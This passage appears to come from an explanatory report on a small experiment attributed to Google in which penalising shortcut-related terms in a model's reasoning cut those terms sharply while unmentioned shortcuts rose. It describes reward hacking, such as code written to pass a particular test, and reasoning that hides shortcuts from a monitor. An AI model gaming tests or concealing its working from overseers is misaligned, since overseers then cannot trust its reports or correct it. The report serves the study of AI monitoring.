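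As a rough estimate, if the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Telltale terms therefore declined much more steeply than open discussion of shortcuts, and someone who tracked only those terms would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

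In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the model's reasoning, the terms appeared about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although both runs were small and Google did not use the first for any product.

The result is consistent with the argument from serial depth. Many shortcuts, such as writing code that passes one particular test, are simple enough that a model may not need to write about them. If so, the penalty removed only text that the model could do without. Google's figures don't show what would happen if a penalty applied to working that the model needed. The model might solve fewer problems, or it might keep the same working and learn to phrase it in ways that avoid the penalty.
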